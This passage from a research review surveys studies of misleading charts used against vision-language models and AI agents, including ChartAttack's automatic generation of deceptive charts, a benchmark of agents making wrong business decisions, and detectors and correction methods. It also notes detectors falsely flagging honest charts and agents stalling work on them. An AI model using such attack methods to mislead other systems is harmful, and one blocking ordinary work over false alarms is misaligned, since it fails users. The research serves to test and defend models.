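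| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.10 | 0.18 | −0.01 | 0.23 |

Larger versions of Qwen3-VL were no more robust than small ones, and the smallest, the 2B model, had the lowest Deception Score of the four. It scored exactly zero on truncated axes and on dual axes, apparently because it gave the same answer to both charts in every pair. Exaggerating the difference between two bars can't mislead a model that ignores the difference. A model that reads charts better has more correct answers that a misleading chart can turn wrong. A low Deception Score is therefore weak evidence that a model is a safe reader unless it also does well on honest charts.

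The inverted axis again misled the models most. On the seven-point scale, a moderate increase is 6 and a moderate decrease is 2, so a model that reverses the direction is off by four points. An average score above 2 suggests that such reversals were common. Only the two Gemini models were largely unaffected, and the few significant shifts they did show could be due to chance. With eight tests at the usual 5% threshold, a model unaffected by any of the designs still has about a one-in-three chance of at least one false positive.

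Stretched and squeezed line charts had little effect in the newer study, significantly shifting only one of the ten models, GPT-4o. The two studies used different charts and mostly different models, so it is hard to tell whether models have become better at handling such charts or the newer test was easier.

### Charts made to deceive

In these studies, researchers chose the misleaders, the design features that make a chart misleading. *ChartAttack* (Ortiz-Barajas, Tonglet and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a language model could choose them. The system receives a chart's specification, a question and the correct answer. It selects from 11 misleaders, changes the design without altering the data, and predicts the wrong answer that each change should produce.

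The accuracy of 19 models fell by an average of 17.2 percentage points on charts from PlotQA. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were among a middle group that lost between 12 and 21 points. The average loss was smaller on charts from two other collections, at 11.5 points for ChartQA and 12.3 points for ChartX.

The attacks were less effective at producing a specific wrong answer. On the PlotQA charts, models switched from a correct answer to the intended wrong one in 11.2% of cases. Since accuracy fell by 17.2 points, at least a third of the lost correct answers must have changed to something other than the intended error. Inverted axes were again among the most effective, lowering accuracy by 19.4 points and producing the intended answer in 15.6% of cases. On the ChartQA charts, 3D effects mostly made the chart unreadable, lowering accuracy by 55.1 points but producing the intended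 answer in only 4.2% of cases.

The misleaders themselves mattered more than how the system chose them. When Ortiz-Barajas and colleagues picked misleaders at random for one model, its accuracy fell by 22.7 points, compared with 25.3 when the system picked them. The random version had no intended answer, so it could not be used to lead a model to a specific wrong answer.

These figures are for charts that are unusually easy to distort. To build the test, Ortiz-Barajas and colleagues first applied misleaders by fixed rules to produce about 139,000 question-and-chart combinations. They kept only those where at least two of three older models answered correctly on the honest chart and wrongly on the misleading one. Before that selection, the misleaders lowered the three models' accuracy from 63.4% to 53.0%, and this 10.4-point drop is a better estimate of an ordinary misleader's effect.

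Before the selection, truncated axes did not lower the three models' scores, which were 63.5% on the honest charts and 63.8% on the truncated ones. The questions differed from those in the earlier experiments, which may explain the apparent conflict between the results. A model that can read the axis can find a bar's value wherever the axis starts. Mahbub and colleagues instead asked how large the difference between two bars was, which can lead a model to compare their heights. A truncated axis is therefore more likely to distort a model's summary of a chart than its answer about a single number.

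The generated charts misled people too. Ortiz-Barajas and colleagues divided 48 participants into two groups, which did about equally well on a first round of honest charts. In the second round, the group that saw honest charts again answered 88.3% correctly, while the group that saw misleading ones answered 71.9% correctly. The participants saw the charts without any surrounding article or caption, so the effect in ordinary reading could be larger or smaller.

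Training a model on misleading charts helped only with charts of the same kind. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small open model, on their PlotQA charts, and its accuracy on new charts from that collection rose from 41.7% to 52.2%. For truncated axes, it rose from 26% to 69%. On misleading charts from ChartX, however, the model got worse on nine of the ten misleaders tested. It also became worse at reading honest charts:

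| Honest charts from | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| PlotQA | 76.6% | 65.8% |
| ChartQA | 91.8% | 80.1% |
| ChartX | 94.5% | 70.6% |

The model seems to have learned what misleading charts look like in one collection and become somewhat worse at reading ordinary charts. Most charts that people give a model are presumably not misleading, so the training could easily cause more errors than it prevents. A larger model or a more varied training set might do better, but the study tested neither.

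### When the answer isn't in the chart

Most of the failures described so far were avoidable. A model that misreads a labelled inverted axis, for example, has all the information it needs to answer correctly. A cherry-picked chart leaves out data the model needs. If the drug chart shows only three of the trial's ten hospitals, a model can read every bar correctly and still have no way to work out the result for the whole trial. It should then say that the chart can't settle the question.

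Ortiz-Barajas and colleagues left selective data out of their attacks because they wanted the correct answer to stay the same. They also ruled out uneven ticks, although a reader can still recover a value if every tick has a number. Tonglet and colleagues included six charts with cherry-picked data. Fourteen of the 19 models they tested got none of the six right, but GPT-4o got five, so at least one model of the time could recognise that data were missing.

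Two other misleaders in Misleading ChartQA can omit essential information. One is a map that shows the number of cases in each region but not the population, which makes a populous region look unhealthy. The models chose the trap answer on these questions 44% of the time and the correct answer 29%. The other is hidden uncertainty, where they chose the trap answer 37% of the time and the correct answer 32%.

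The drug chart has the second problem even when its axis starts at zero, because it doesn't show how many patients took each drug. With 100 patients in each group, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −10 to +18 percentage points, so the new drug could well be worse. With 10,000 in each group, it runs from about 2.6 to 5.4 points, which is good evidence of a real benefit. The bars look the same in both cases, so a model needs the group sizes to determine whether the new drug works better.

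## What happens when an AI agent makes a business decision from a misleading chart?

A person who gets a wrong answer about a chart can still catch the mistake before acting on it, but an AI agent, a model that operates software on a user's behalf, may act before anyone checks. Suppose a hospital group asks an agent to read the drug chart on a dashboard and fill in a purchasing form. If the axis starts at 48, the agent may conclude that the new drug is three times as good, choose "replace the old drug" from a menu and submit the form. The form records the choice but not how the agent read the chart, so the order looks ordinary to whoever handles it next.

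In *When Charts Deceive Web Agents*, Li, Han and colleagues (2026) measured how often agents make this kind of mistake. Their test, MisVisAgentBench, has 140 office tasks, each in two versions that differ only in whether the chart is misleading or honest. They started with 508 misleading charts, mostly from Misleading ChartQA and *The Perils of Chart Deception*, and kept those that could plausibly change a decision. Four researchers then reviewed every task.

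Each task runs on a small website. The agent receives screenshots and a summary of the page's text and controls. It opens a dashboard, inspects the chart, goes to a form, picks an option from a menu and submits it. It might have to decide which region gets priority, whether to escalate a case, how to respond to a trend or whether the evidence supports a broad claim. The options lead to three kinds of outcome:

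- **Success:** the agent picks the action that the data support.
- **Misleading failure:** it picks the action that the chart's design suggests.
- **Irrelevant action:** it picks a valid option that doesn't settle the question.

A run can also time out before the agent submits anything.

In 34 tasks, the largest group, the chart has a title or note that the plotted data contradict or don't support. Another 26 charts show cherry-picked data, and 19 have reversed scales. Some tasks let the agent respond sensibly to missing data. In one, the chart covers only a few monitoring sites, and the correct choice is to ask for a review of the wider population.

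### Success falls from 77% to 43%

The 13 models completed 77.4% of the tasks on average with honest charts and 43.2% with misleading ones. Chance explains little of this drop. In 689 of the 1,820 combinations of model and task, the agent succeeded with the honest chart and failed with the misleading one, while the reverse happened in 67.

Li and colleagues' main measure is paired robust accuracy, the share of tasks that an agent completes correctly in both versions. For N tasks, it is

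(1/N) × Σ (C × M)

where C is 1 if the agent succeeds with the honest chart and 0 if it fails, and M is the same for the misleading chart. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, completed 119 tasks with the honest chart and 76 with the misleading one, but only 71 with both, so it scores 71 / 140 = 50.7%. The last column below shows how many of the tasks that an agent completed with the honest chart it then failed with the misleading one.

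| Model | Honest chart | Misleading chart | Both (paired robust accuracy) | Completed tasks lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 85.0% | 54.3% | 50.7% | 40.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.6% | 51.4% | 49.3% | 41.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 82.9% | 48.6% | 45.7% | 44.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 87.1% | 45.0% | 45.0% | 48.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 73.6% | 48.6% | 41.4% | 43.7% |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 76.4% | 42.1% | 40.0% | 47.7% |
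| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 77.9% | 39.3% | 37.9% | 51.4% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 71.4% | 44.3% | 37.9% | 47.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 80.0% | 37.1% | 35.7% | 55.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 83.6% | 36.4% | 34.3% | 59.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 67.9% | 41.4% | 34.3% | 49.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 60.7% | 45.0% | 34.3% | 43.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash | 76.4% | 28.6% | 27.9% | 63.6% |

An agent's success with honest charts did not predict how well it resisted misleading ones. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol did equally well with honest charts, but when the charts were misleading, GPT-5.5 lost 59% of its completed tasks and GPT-5.6 Sol lost 41%. Across the 13 models, the correlation between success with honest charts and the share of completed tasks retained was −0.07, or practically zero.

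A model that resists misleading charts when answering questions may not resist them when making business decisions either. Gemini 2.5 Pro was barely misled when Mahbub and colleagues asked it about deceptive charts, yet the later Gemini 3 Pro lost 45% of its completed tasks here. The charts may explain the difference, since Mahbub and colleagues used no false titles or cherry-picked data.

Li and colleagues attribute 689 failures to the misleading chart. In 616 of them the agent made the wrong choice the chart was designed to induce, in 25 it took an irrelevant action, and in 48 it timed out. Excluding timeouts, the agent made the intended wrong choice in 96% of these failures. The form's design contributes to that figure, because a competent agent has little reason to pick an option that doesn't settle the question. But many business forms offer a similarly short list of choices, so whoever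 draws the chart could often predict which wrong one the agent will pick.

A misled agent also gives few signs of trouble. With misleading charts, agents took only 0.2 more steps on average, and they took at least two extra steps in just 94 of the 1,820 cases. Li and colleagues see this as evidence that misleading charts make decisions take more work. The effect is real but small, and a supervisor who watched for extra steps would miss most of the errors.

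### One task, step by step

In one task, the agent must find the largest source of a city's water and send it for further review. On the misleading chart, the groundwater bar is the tallest but is labeled 29.8%, while the shorter surface water bar is labeled 41.2%. Surface water is therefore the correct choice, although the bar heights suggest groundwater.

Claude Opus 4.7 opened the dashboard and then the form. With its second step, it wrote that the labels didn't match the bar heights and that it would trust the numbers. It then selected groundwater, writing that "Groundwater's bar is tallest". If it had submitted the form then, the wrong source would have gone to review. Instead, in the next step, it compared the two percentages and changed the selection to surface water. It selected surface water twice more and submitted the form on the seventh step.

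The model stated the right rule one step before breaking it, so an explanation that mentions the problem doesn't guarantee the right action. Li and colleagues caution that such explanations may not reveal the model's actual reasoning. They also chose this case from successful runs, so it doesn't show how often agents catch themselves. In another task, a chart had a title about falling case numbers, but the plotted cases rose from about 1,000 to 2,900. Eight of the 13 models chose the action that fitted the title.

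### A warning and a written policy

Agents may not look for faults in a chart unless asked to. In *Making AI Agents Evaluate Misleading Charts without Nudging*, Panda had an agent rate deliberately flawed charts for attractiveness and readability, and it often still gave them fairly high ratings. Li and colleagues warned six commercial agents that the dashboard might contain a misleading chart and told them to check its axes, scales, labels and values before acting.

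The warning raised average success with misleading charts from 40.8% to 45.6%, still far below the 76.4% that the same agents achieved with non-misleading charts. GPT-5.5 improved a lot, but several others barely changed or got worse. Only the misleading versions included the warning, so the experiment can't show whether the warning would make agents distrust good charts.

Another test measured whether a more detailed written policy helped GPT-5.4 in CUGA, a ready-made agent framework. The policy told the agent to identify the comparison it needed, inspect the axes and legend, and follow the printed numbers when they conflicted with the size of the marks. With misleading charts, the agent completed 57 of the 140 tasks without the policy and 60 with it. It gained 20 tasks that it had failed without the policy and lost 17 that it had completed. The difference in total completions could easily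 be due to chance (p = 0.74). Each version ran only once, so many of the 37 changed outcomes may reflect variation between runs.

### What the test leaves open

The websites are synthetic, and the main results come from a single way of controlling the browser. Using another, CUGA, made little difference for GPT-5.4, at least. Its result with honest charts was 80.0% in both setups, and with misleading charts it was 37.1% in the main experiment and 40.7% in CUGA.

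Real dashboards also let users filter the data or open several views, which could help an agent or be too hard for it to use. In *DashboardQA* (2025), which used interactive dashboards that were not misleading, the best agent at the time answered only 38.7% of 405 questions correctly. Li and colleagues selected charts that could change a decision, so the 34-point drop estimates the harm from such charts, not how common they are in business.

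The newest models tested, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, did best with misleading charts, but GPT-5.5 had done slightly worse than GPT-5.4, and Claude Opus 4.7 worse than Opus 4.6. The results don't include GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 4 or Claude Opus 5.5, which read specialised charts much better than their predecessors. However, among the 13 models tested, better reading of honest charts did not predict resistance to misleading ones.

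### Distorted graphs in company reports

Companies have a motive to draw flattering charts, and accounting researchers have spent decades measuring the results. One of their measures, the graph discrepancy index, is the lie factor minus one, expressed as a percentage. For the truncated drug chart, whose lie factor is 25, it is 2,400%. The index becomes enormous when the data barely change, so other researchers proposed the relative graph discrepancy:

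(g₂ − g₃) / g₃

Here g₂ is the height of the last bar, and g₃ is the height it would have if it were drawn in proportion to the first. In the drug chart, the bars are 2 and 6 units tall, but the second should be 2 × 54 / 50 = 2.16 units. The discrepancy is therefore (6 − 2.16) / 2.16 = 178%.

*The (mis)use of graphs* (Bravo, 2020), a master's thesis that reviews this research, reports that the share of graphs with material distortion ranged from 19.4% in Norwegian reports for 2014 to 73% in Portuguese reports for 2009. The studies used different measures and thresholds, so these figures are a poor basis for comparing countries. The distortions tended to make the company look better, except in Norway.

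Companies can also make themselves look better by choosing what to graph, for example by showing earnings only in years when they rise. Melis and Aresu found in *Analyst Following, Country's Financial Development, and the Selective Use of Graphical Information* that greater demand for information seemed to encourage selective graphs. An agent that sees only the graphs can't tell which ones the company left out.

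It is less clear how much these graphs affect investors. *Measurement distortion of graphs in corporate reports* (Beattie and Jones, 2002) concluded from an experiment that distortion above 10% can mislead readers, especially those with less financial knowledge. *Perceptions of company performance* (Wills, 2023) found that manipulated graphs and text had no significant effect on which of two fictitious companies participants chose. Both results could be right, since a reader can get an exaggerated impression of growth and still make the same investment.

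The US Code of Federal Regulations (2013) requires any graphs in a prospectus, the document in which a company offers securities to investors, to be drawn to scale, consistent with the financial statements and not misleading. The rule sets no numerical tolerance and does not cover a company's internal dashboards.

Auditors offer less protection against misleading graphs than a reader might assume. Bravo notes that they audit the financial statements and have no formal procedure for auditing graphs. Similarly, the Journal of Accountancy reported in 2002 that US auditors did not have to test the data in an annual report's graphs. They did have to make sure that the graphs didn't materially contradict the financial statements, according to Burgess in *The effects of graphical distortion of accounting information on financial judgements*. A bar chart with correct labels and a truncated axis might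 well pass that check.

Most studies of distortion cover reports from before 2015, but charts have not become rarer. *Data Visualization and Infographics in 10-K Filings* (Christensen, Fronk and colleagues, 2024) found a dramatic increase in infographics in the annual reports US companies file with the securities regulator.

### Tests of models on financial charts

There is little direct evidence on how misleading charts affect AI analysts' decisions. None of the tests below gives a model a distorted company graph and records what it then recommends. The benchmarks for language models in finance listed in *From SEC Filings to Financial Signals* (2026) mostly use text and financial statements, and those that include charts use undistorted ones.

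*FinChart-Bench* (Shu, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) tested 25 models on 1,200 charts from company presentations. Claude Sonnet 4 answered 97% of true-or-false questions correctly but only 64% of open questions that required a number, which was still the best result on that type. The leading models did well when the values were printed on the chart and poorly when they had to read them off an axis. The scoring probably exaggerates this weakness, because an answer had to match the reference exactly, so even a very close reading of an unlabelled bar counted as wrong.

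In *MoCA-Agent* (Abdallah, Elmadany and colleagues, 2026), a model transcribed each chart into a table, then several specialised agents checked the facts, units and formulas before a program calculated the answer. This later system averaged 85.6% across FinChart-Bench, slightly above the 84.3% scored by Claude Sonnet 4, the best model in the original study. It also used a newer model, so the gain can't be credited to the checking alone.

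An agent that reads charts well can still get a lot wrong. *FinMTM* (Zhang, Gan and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 models on questions about financial charts and reports, and on tasks that required outside financial tools. Gemini 3 Pro scored 92.1 out of 100 on single-choice questions but 54.3 on the tool tasks, and 48.3 on those tasks when the researchers obscured details such as company names. The scores measure different things, since the tool tasks also give credit for good planning, but the models were clearly much less dependable on the tool tasks.

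*E2A-Bench* (Wang, Xu and Wang, 2026) is the test closest to an AI analyst's work. In it, 20 models received 30 days of trading data for each of 323 large Chinese companies, as text, as a price chart or as both. The models had to recommend buying, selling or holding, or say they were uncertain, and give their reasons and confidence. A program checked the reasons against facts computed from the data, such as whether trading volume had risen. The test doesn't measure whether the advice would have made money.

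Even the model with the fewest unsupported claims, the small Gemma-4-E2B, made claims that the data did not support 39.9% of the time. It also recommended buying or selling in only 6.4% of cases. To account for such reluctance, the researchers multiplied the share of cases with a buy or sell recommendation by three factors:

reliability = share with a recommendation × (1 − unsupported claims) × (1 − contradictory reasoning) × (1 − overconfidence)

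Qwen2.5-VL-3B scored highest at 32.1%, and Gemma scored 5.1%. But the formula counts every "hold" as a failure, even when the evidence is weak. Dividing each score by the share of cases with a recommendation gives roughly 80% for Gemma and 39% for Qwen. An investor might reasonably prefer Gemma, which seldom made a recommendation but gave much sounder reasons when it did.

Extra training on financial material biased models towards buy recommendations. In the pairs of models that allowed a direct comparison, the specialised version's ratio of buy to sell recommendations was 4.2 to 4.7 times that of the model it was built from. A model with this bias could do harm even when the charts are accurate, and a chart that exaggerates growth would also push it towards buying.

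It is also unclear how much the models use the image of a price chart. *Do VLMs Truly "Read" Candlesticks?* (Hu, Xiao and Xu, 2026) reports that earlier studies had not established whether such images improve models' forecasts. Trading tests often leave images out. In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026), GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash received prices and sometimes a news headline, all as text. When the headline appeared, all three sold their entire holding.

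## Can a misleading chart be detected or corrected before the model answers?

A company that lets an AI agent act on its dashboards could check each chart for misleaders and hold back the suspicious ones. It could also convert every chart into a form that is harder to misread, such as a table of numbers. A model can do well at one task and badly at the other. It might detect that the drug chart's axis starts at 48 and still describe the new drug as three times as good, or it might read both values correctly without flagging the chart as misleading.

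### Flagging misleading charts

*Is this chart lying to me?* (Tonglet, Zimny and colleagues, 2025) introduced Misviz, a set of 2,604 real charts from the web, 1,791 of which contain at least one of 12 misleaders. The researchers gave several models the definitions of the misleaders and asked which ones, if any, affected each chart. They also tested a small classifier they had trained on synthetic charts and a linter, which applies fixed rules to a chart's axis labels.

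The study doesn't list false alarms separately, but the rates in the third column follow from its other figures:

| Detector | Misleading charts flagged | Honest charts flagged | All misleaders named correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 94% | 39% | 54% |
| o3 | 90% | 32% | 59% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 87% | 60% | 27% |
| Trained classifier | 92% | 71% | 12% |
| Linter | 20% | 27% | 7% |

About 69% of the test charts were misleading, so a detector that flagged every chart would be right about 69% of the time. Qwen was right 72% of the time and GPT-4.1 84%. These scores may overstate how well the models detect misleading charts. The honest charts came from a forum for well-made charts, and most of the misleading ones came from sites that collect bad ones, so a model could classify some charts correctly just by recognising polished design.

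In 14 of 30 sampled errors on real charts, GPT-4.1 understood the chart but misapplied the definition. For example, it reported a dual axis because a chart had two lines, although both lines used the same axis. Another 10 errors came from misjudging the size of bars or pie slices.

The linter failed for a different reason. It depends on another model to extract the axis labels, and that model had learned from charts drawn with a single program and often failed on real ones. A linter is therefore more useful to someone who has the code behind a chart, such as the operator of a dashboard. On synthetic charts, 99% of the charts it flagged were misleading, and it found half of all the misleading ones even though its rules cover only six of the 12 misleaders. But the rules would also flag some reasonable charts, such as one of a patient's fever, because they count any vertical axis that starts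 above zero as truncated.

### Better prompts and harder charts

MisVisFix, a dashboard that Das and Mueller built on GPT-4.5 and Claude 3.7, did much better. Its prompt lists 74 known chart problems and has the models examine the chart type, axes, colours and data in turn. On 450 charts, 94% of the problems it reported were real, and it found 98% of the real ones. For the same models without this prompting, the figures were 72% and 66%. This is a little surprising, because in earlier work reviewed by Tonglet and colleagues, detection got worse as the prompt listed more misleaders.

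MisVisFix may not do as well on other charts. Only 90 of the 450 charts in its test were valid, and the scores count individual problems, so they don't show how many valid charts the system wrongly flagged. The misleading charts came from a published collection that Misviz also used, but Misviz had to discard images that displayed the name of the misleader or showed a corrected version alongside. Any such images left in the MisVisFix test would have made detection easier.

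Detection was much worse on charts from social media. In *True (VIS) Lies*, Blasilli and Angelini (2026) showed 16 models 2,336 tweets about COVID-19, half of them with misleading charts. They told the models that a chart might be misleading but didn't list errors to look for. The models scored between 0.04 and 0.23 on the Matthews correlation coefficient, where 1 means perfect classification and 0 means guessing.

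GPT-5.4 did best, flagging 86% of the misleading charts, but it also flagged about two-thirds of the honest ones, so only 56% of the charts it flagged were misleading. Gemma 3 called 99.7% of the charts misleading. The models' explanations were little help in telling correct flags from false ones, because they were similar for misleading and honest charts and varied mainly with the chart's subject.

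Detection is difficult partly because of the kinds of errors involved. Many of the misleading tweets contained errors of reasoning, such as cherry-picked dates or an unsupported claim about what caused a trend, and Misviz excludes such cases. People may also disagree about whether such a chart is misleading.

Blasilli and Angelini also tested the models on 130 charts from VisLies, a gallery of deceptive charts collected by visualisation researchers. GPT-5.4 flagged 92% to 94% of them, depending on the prompt. Gemma 3 flagged 99%, but this means little because it flags almost everything. VisLies has no honest charts, so it can't be used to measure false alarms.

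### Accusations against corrected charts

Seto and colleagues tested for false alarms directly. They took 2,855 charts from Misleading ChartQA, then edited the code of 285 charts to remove the misleading feature. Three models received the names and definitions of the misleaders and had to list every one they found, or return an empty list if there were none. The table shows how many misleaders each model named wrongly:

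| Model | On 2,855 misleading charts | Per chart | On 285 corrected charts | Per chart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2,291 | 0.8 | 250 | 0.9 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 4,364 | 1.5 | 418 | 1.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 5,191 | 1.8 | 625 | 2.2 |

A model can make several accusations about one chart, so these counts don't show how many corrected charts it found no flaws in. But each model made about as many false accusations per chart whether or not the chart had a real flaw. The models' tendency to find faults seems to depend little on the chart.

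Some of the accusations are debatable. The most common one overall was that something in the chart was too small, which depends on the reader and the screen. Claude most often alleged cherry-picking, which a model usually can't confirm or rule out without the data the chart leaves out. Seto and colleagues also dropped two misleaders, missing data and hidden uncertainty, because those charts didn't seem misleading without their accompanying questions, so whether a chart misleads can depend on what someone wants to learn from it.

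### What false alarms cost

False alarms matter more when misleading charts are rare. Suppose 100 of a company's 1,000 charts are misleading. If GPT-4.1 performed as it did on Misviz, it would flag 94 of them, along with about 350 of the 900 honest charts, so only about one flag in five would be right. Staff who had to check every flag would have good reason to start ignoring them, and an agent that refused to act on flagged charts would stop work on more than a third of the honest ones.

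In peer review, a false alarm can also become an accusation against an author. When Blasilli and Angelini told models that the VisLies charts were misleading, the models rated deliberate deception much higher as an explanation. The charts were misleading, but that alone doesn't show intent to deceive.

### Six ways to correct the answer

In a study of 19 models and 17 kinds of misleading design, Tonglet and colleagues also tested six ways to help a model answer correctly. They used three small open models that had done worse than guessing on misleading charts. Four of the methods kept the chart in the prompt and added the axis labels as text, a table of the chart's values, both of these, or a warning that described the misleading design. The models extracted the labels and tables themselves.

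The remaining two methods took the original chart away. In table-based answering, the vision-language model turns the chart into a table, and a text-only model answers from the table alone. In redrawing, the text-only model writes code that plots the table as a new chart with standard settings, and the vision-language model answers from that. These are the average results for the three models:

| Method | Correct on misleading charts | Correct on honest charts |
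|---|---|---|
| Original chart only | 23.6% | 54.1% |
| Chart and warning | 25.7% | 54.6% |
| Chart and axis labels | 24.5% | 52.2% |
| Chart and table | 25.0% | 49.2% |
| Chart, labels and table | 25.7% | 50.5% |
| Table-based answering | 42.0% | 47.0% |
| Redrawn chart | 32.4% | 50.5% |

Only the methods that removed the misleading chart made a significant difference. Table-based answering raised individual models' accuracy by up to 19.6 percentage points. Redrawing the chart significantly helped two of the three models but barely helped the third. Giving a model both the table and the original chart barely helped, because the models tended to rely on the chart. The warning did little even though it described the actual misleader, which a real system would first have to detect. General warnings also did little for the business agents in the previous section.

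One of the test charts shows how removing the picture can help. It plots a country's GDP per head from 2000 to 2009, and the question is whether GDP grew faster from 2000 to 2003 than from 2005 to 2008. The ticks on the vertical axis are unevenly spaced, so the slope of the line is a poor guide to growth. The table has these values:

| Period | Start | End | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000–2003 | 10,000 | 25,000 | 15,000 |
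| 2005–2008 | 31,000 | 38,000 | 7,000 |

GDP rose by 5,000 a year in the first period and by about 2,300 a year in the second, so the statement is true however the slopes look. A text-only model can work this out by subtraction. If the model redraws the chart with even ticks, the line becomes about twice as steep in the first period as in the second, which matches the numbers.

### When correction is worth it

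Both successful methods lowered the average score on honest charts, although the loss was statistically significant only for table-based answering, and only in two of the three models. Whether a method helps overall therefore depends on how common misleading charts are. If p is the share of charts that are misleading, table-based answering breaks even when its gain on those charts equals its loss on the rest:

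18.4 × p = 7.0 × (1 − p)

This gives p = 28%. Below that share, using the method on every chart would cause more errors than it prevents. Redrawing has about the same break-even point because its gain and loss are both about half as large.

A detector can reduce the damage by sending only suspicious charts for correction. If it performed as GPT-4.1 did on Misviz, it would send 94% of misleading charts and 39% of honest ones to table-based answering, and the break-even point would fall to about 14%. This estimate is rough because it combines results from different models and charts and assumes that the detector's mistakes are unrelated to the answering model's. Still, reducing false alarms would make correction more useful, even if the correction itself didn't improve.

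Table-based answering and redrawing have helped newer models less. Zhang and colleagues retested both methods on Qwen3-VL-8B with questions from Misleading ChartQA. Table-based answering raised the score by only 3.6 points, and redrawing lowered it by 1.3. Tonglet and colleagues found that redrawing raised GPT-5-mini's score by 2.8 points on misleading charts but lowered it by 3.2 on honest ones. With table-based answering, scores were 9.1 points lower on misleading charts and 20.1 points lower on honest ones. However, this is not a fair comparison, because the answers from tables came from Qwen2.5-7B, a much weaker reasoner than GPT-5-mini. A fairer test would have GPT-5-mini answer from the tables.

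### Errors in the extracted table

Both methods depend on table extraction, and a misleader can spoil that step too. Tonglet and colleagues checked the tables that InternVL2.5-8B produced from misleading charts:

| Misleader | Tables extracted correctly |
|---|---|
| Marks that contradict the printed values | 86% |
| Truncated axis | 81% |
| Cherry-picking | 67% |
| Uneven ticks | 50% |
| Inverted axis | 15% |
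| 3D effects | 8% |
| Dual axes | 0% |

Extraction works well when the model can copy a printed value or line up the top of a bar with the axis. It fails badly on inverted axes, which were also the design most likely to reverse a model's conclusion in the studies of question answering. Given two charts of the same CD sales, the model extracted shipments rising from 33 to 90 over four years from the chart with a normal axis, and falling from 50 to 15 from the chart with an inverted axis. Redrawing the chart from the wrong table would produce a conventional chart of a false trend, without the inverted axis that might have warned a careful reader.

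On charts with two y-axes, the model sometimes read both lines against the same axis. On one chart, it used the left axis for the first four years and the right axis for the fifth. Each of the three models extracted identical tables from the honest and misleading charts of the same data in only four of 56 pairs.

Errors in the table carried over into the redrawn charts. In a sample of 30 redrawn charts, 11 to 13 had both the right design and values, depending on the model. The most common fault was wrong numbers in the correct type of chart. The method couldn't redraw maps because the plotting software didn't support them well enough.

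An inaccurate table can also lead to a correct answer. On some questions, the correct response was that the chart didn't contain enough information, and the text-only model chose it only because the extraction had lost some values. Some of the gains from table-based answering are therefore due to luck.

### Checking the picture against the numbers

Zhang and colleagues tried to keep the useful parts of both the picture and the text. Their method, ChartCynics, examines a chart along two separate paths and compares the results.

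1. **The visual path.** A program crops the title, legend and axes so that the model can see them at a larger size. The model looks for anything unusual, such as an axis that starts at 15,000, and writes an instruction such as to ignore the bars' heights and read the tick values. It doesn't see the question at this stage, so it can't look for evidence to support an answer it already prefers.
2. **The data path.** A text-recognition system copies all the words and numbers in the chart into a structured document.
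3. **The comparison.** A model receives both reports and the question. It restates the instruction, matches the numbers to the items in the question, names the misleader and checks whether the evidence is sufficient. It then has to explain why the trap answer is wrong.

The method works with existing models, but Zhang and colleagues also trained a version of Qwen3-VL-8B for it. They first fine-tuned the model on 5,238 worked explanations from a larger model. They then used reinforcement learning, in which the model tries many answers and receives a score for each. A correct answer earned one point and a trap answer cost two. The table shows the results on 305 questions from Misleading ChartQA and on 110 misleading charts from other studies:

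| Model and method | Misleading ChartQA: correct | Misleading ChartQA: trap answer | Other charts: correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 45.6% | 40.0% | 35.5% |
| with ChartCynics | 60.7% | 24.3% | 47.5% |
| with ChartCynics and training | 74.4% | 11.2% | 64.6% |
| o4-mini | 55.1% | 34.4% | 69.1% |
| with ChartCynics | 71.8% | 18.7% | 79.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.5% | 19.3% | 68.2% |
| with ChartCynics | 81.3% | 9.5% | 86.4% |

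These are large improvements, and unlike the simpler methods, ChartCynics also helped a strong recent model. With ChartCynics, Gemini 3.1 Pro gave about half as many trap answers on Misleading ChartQA. The Qwen model was trained on other questions from that benchmark, so its score there could partly reflect familiarity. But training also added 17 points on the charts from other studies, which suggests that the model learned something more general.

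The size of the gain for the untrained Qwen model is less certain because Zhang and colleagues put the plain model at 52.1%, rather than 45.6%, in a separate experiment that tested each part's contribution. From that baseline, ChartCynics added 8.5 points instead of 15. Enlarged crops alone accounted for more than half of that smaller gain. They reduced ordinary mistakes but left the share of trap answers unchanged at 27.2%, so the chart misled the model just as often even when the axis was easier to see.

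A method that asks a model to name a chart's misleading feature might find one where none exists. Zhang and colleagues checked this with 122 honest charts, on which the untrained version of ChartCynics answered 94.3% of questions correctly. They compared it with ChartMoE, a specialised chart model that scored 88.5%, but not with the same model without ChartCynics. Accuracy on honest charts therefore didn't collapse, but ChartCynics may still have lowered it modestly. They didn't report the same check for the trained version. It matters more there because fine-tuning on ChartAttack's misleading charts had made another small model worse at reading honest ones.

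### Unlabelled bars and missing hospitals

ChartCynics treats a number printed on a bar or point as reliable. If the chart has only axis ticks, ChartCynics tells the model to distrust the copied numbers and rely more on the visual report. That is sensible, but it means the numbers offer the least protection when the model has to judge the marks by eye.

Suppose the drug chart has an axis from 48 to 56 and no labels on its bars. The text-recognition system would copy 48, 50, 52, 54 and 56 from the axis without linking any of them to a drug. The visual path could report that the axis is truncated, but the model would still have to trace the top of each bar to the correct tick. If it misread the new drug's bar as 56, a table or redrawn chart would repeat the error.

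If the chart shows only three of the trial's ten hospitals, even perfect extraction produces a table of three hospitals. Neither redrawing the chart nor comparing the picture with the text can recover the data for the other seven. ChartCynics lets the model answer that it can't tell. MisVisFix lets users upload the original dataset when extraction fails. With the full trial data, a model could calculate the overall recovery rates without the chart.

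## How can changes to an image's pixels change a model's judgement?

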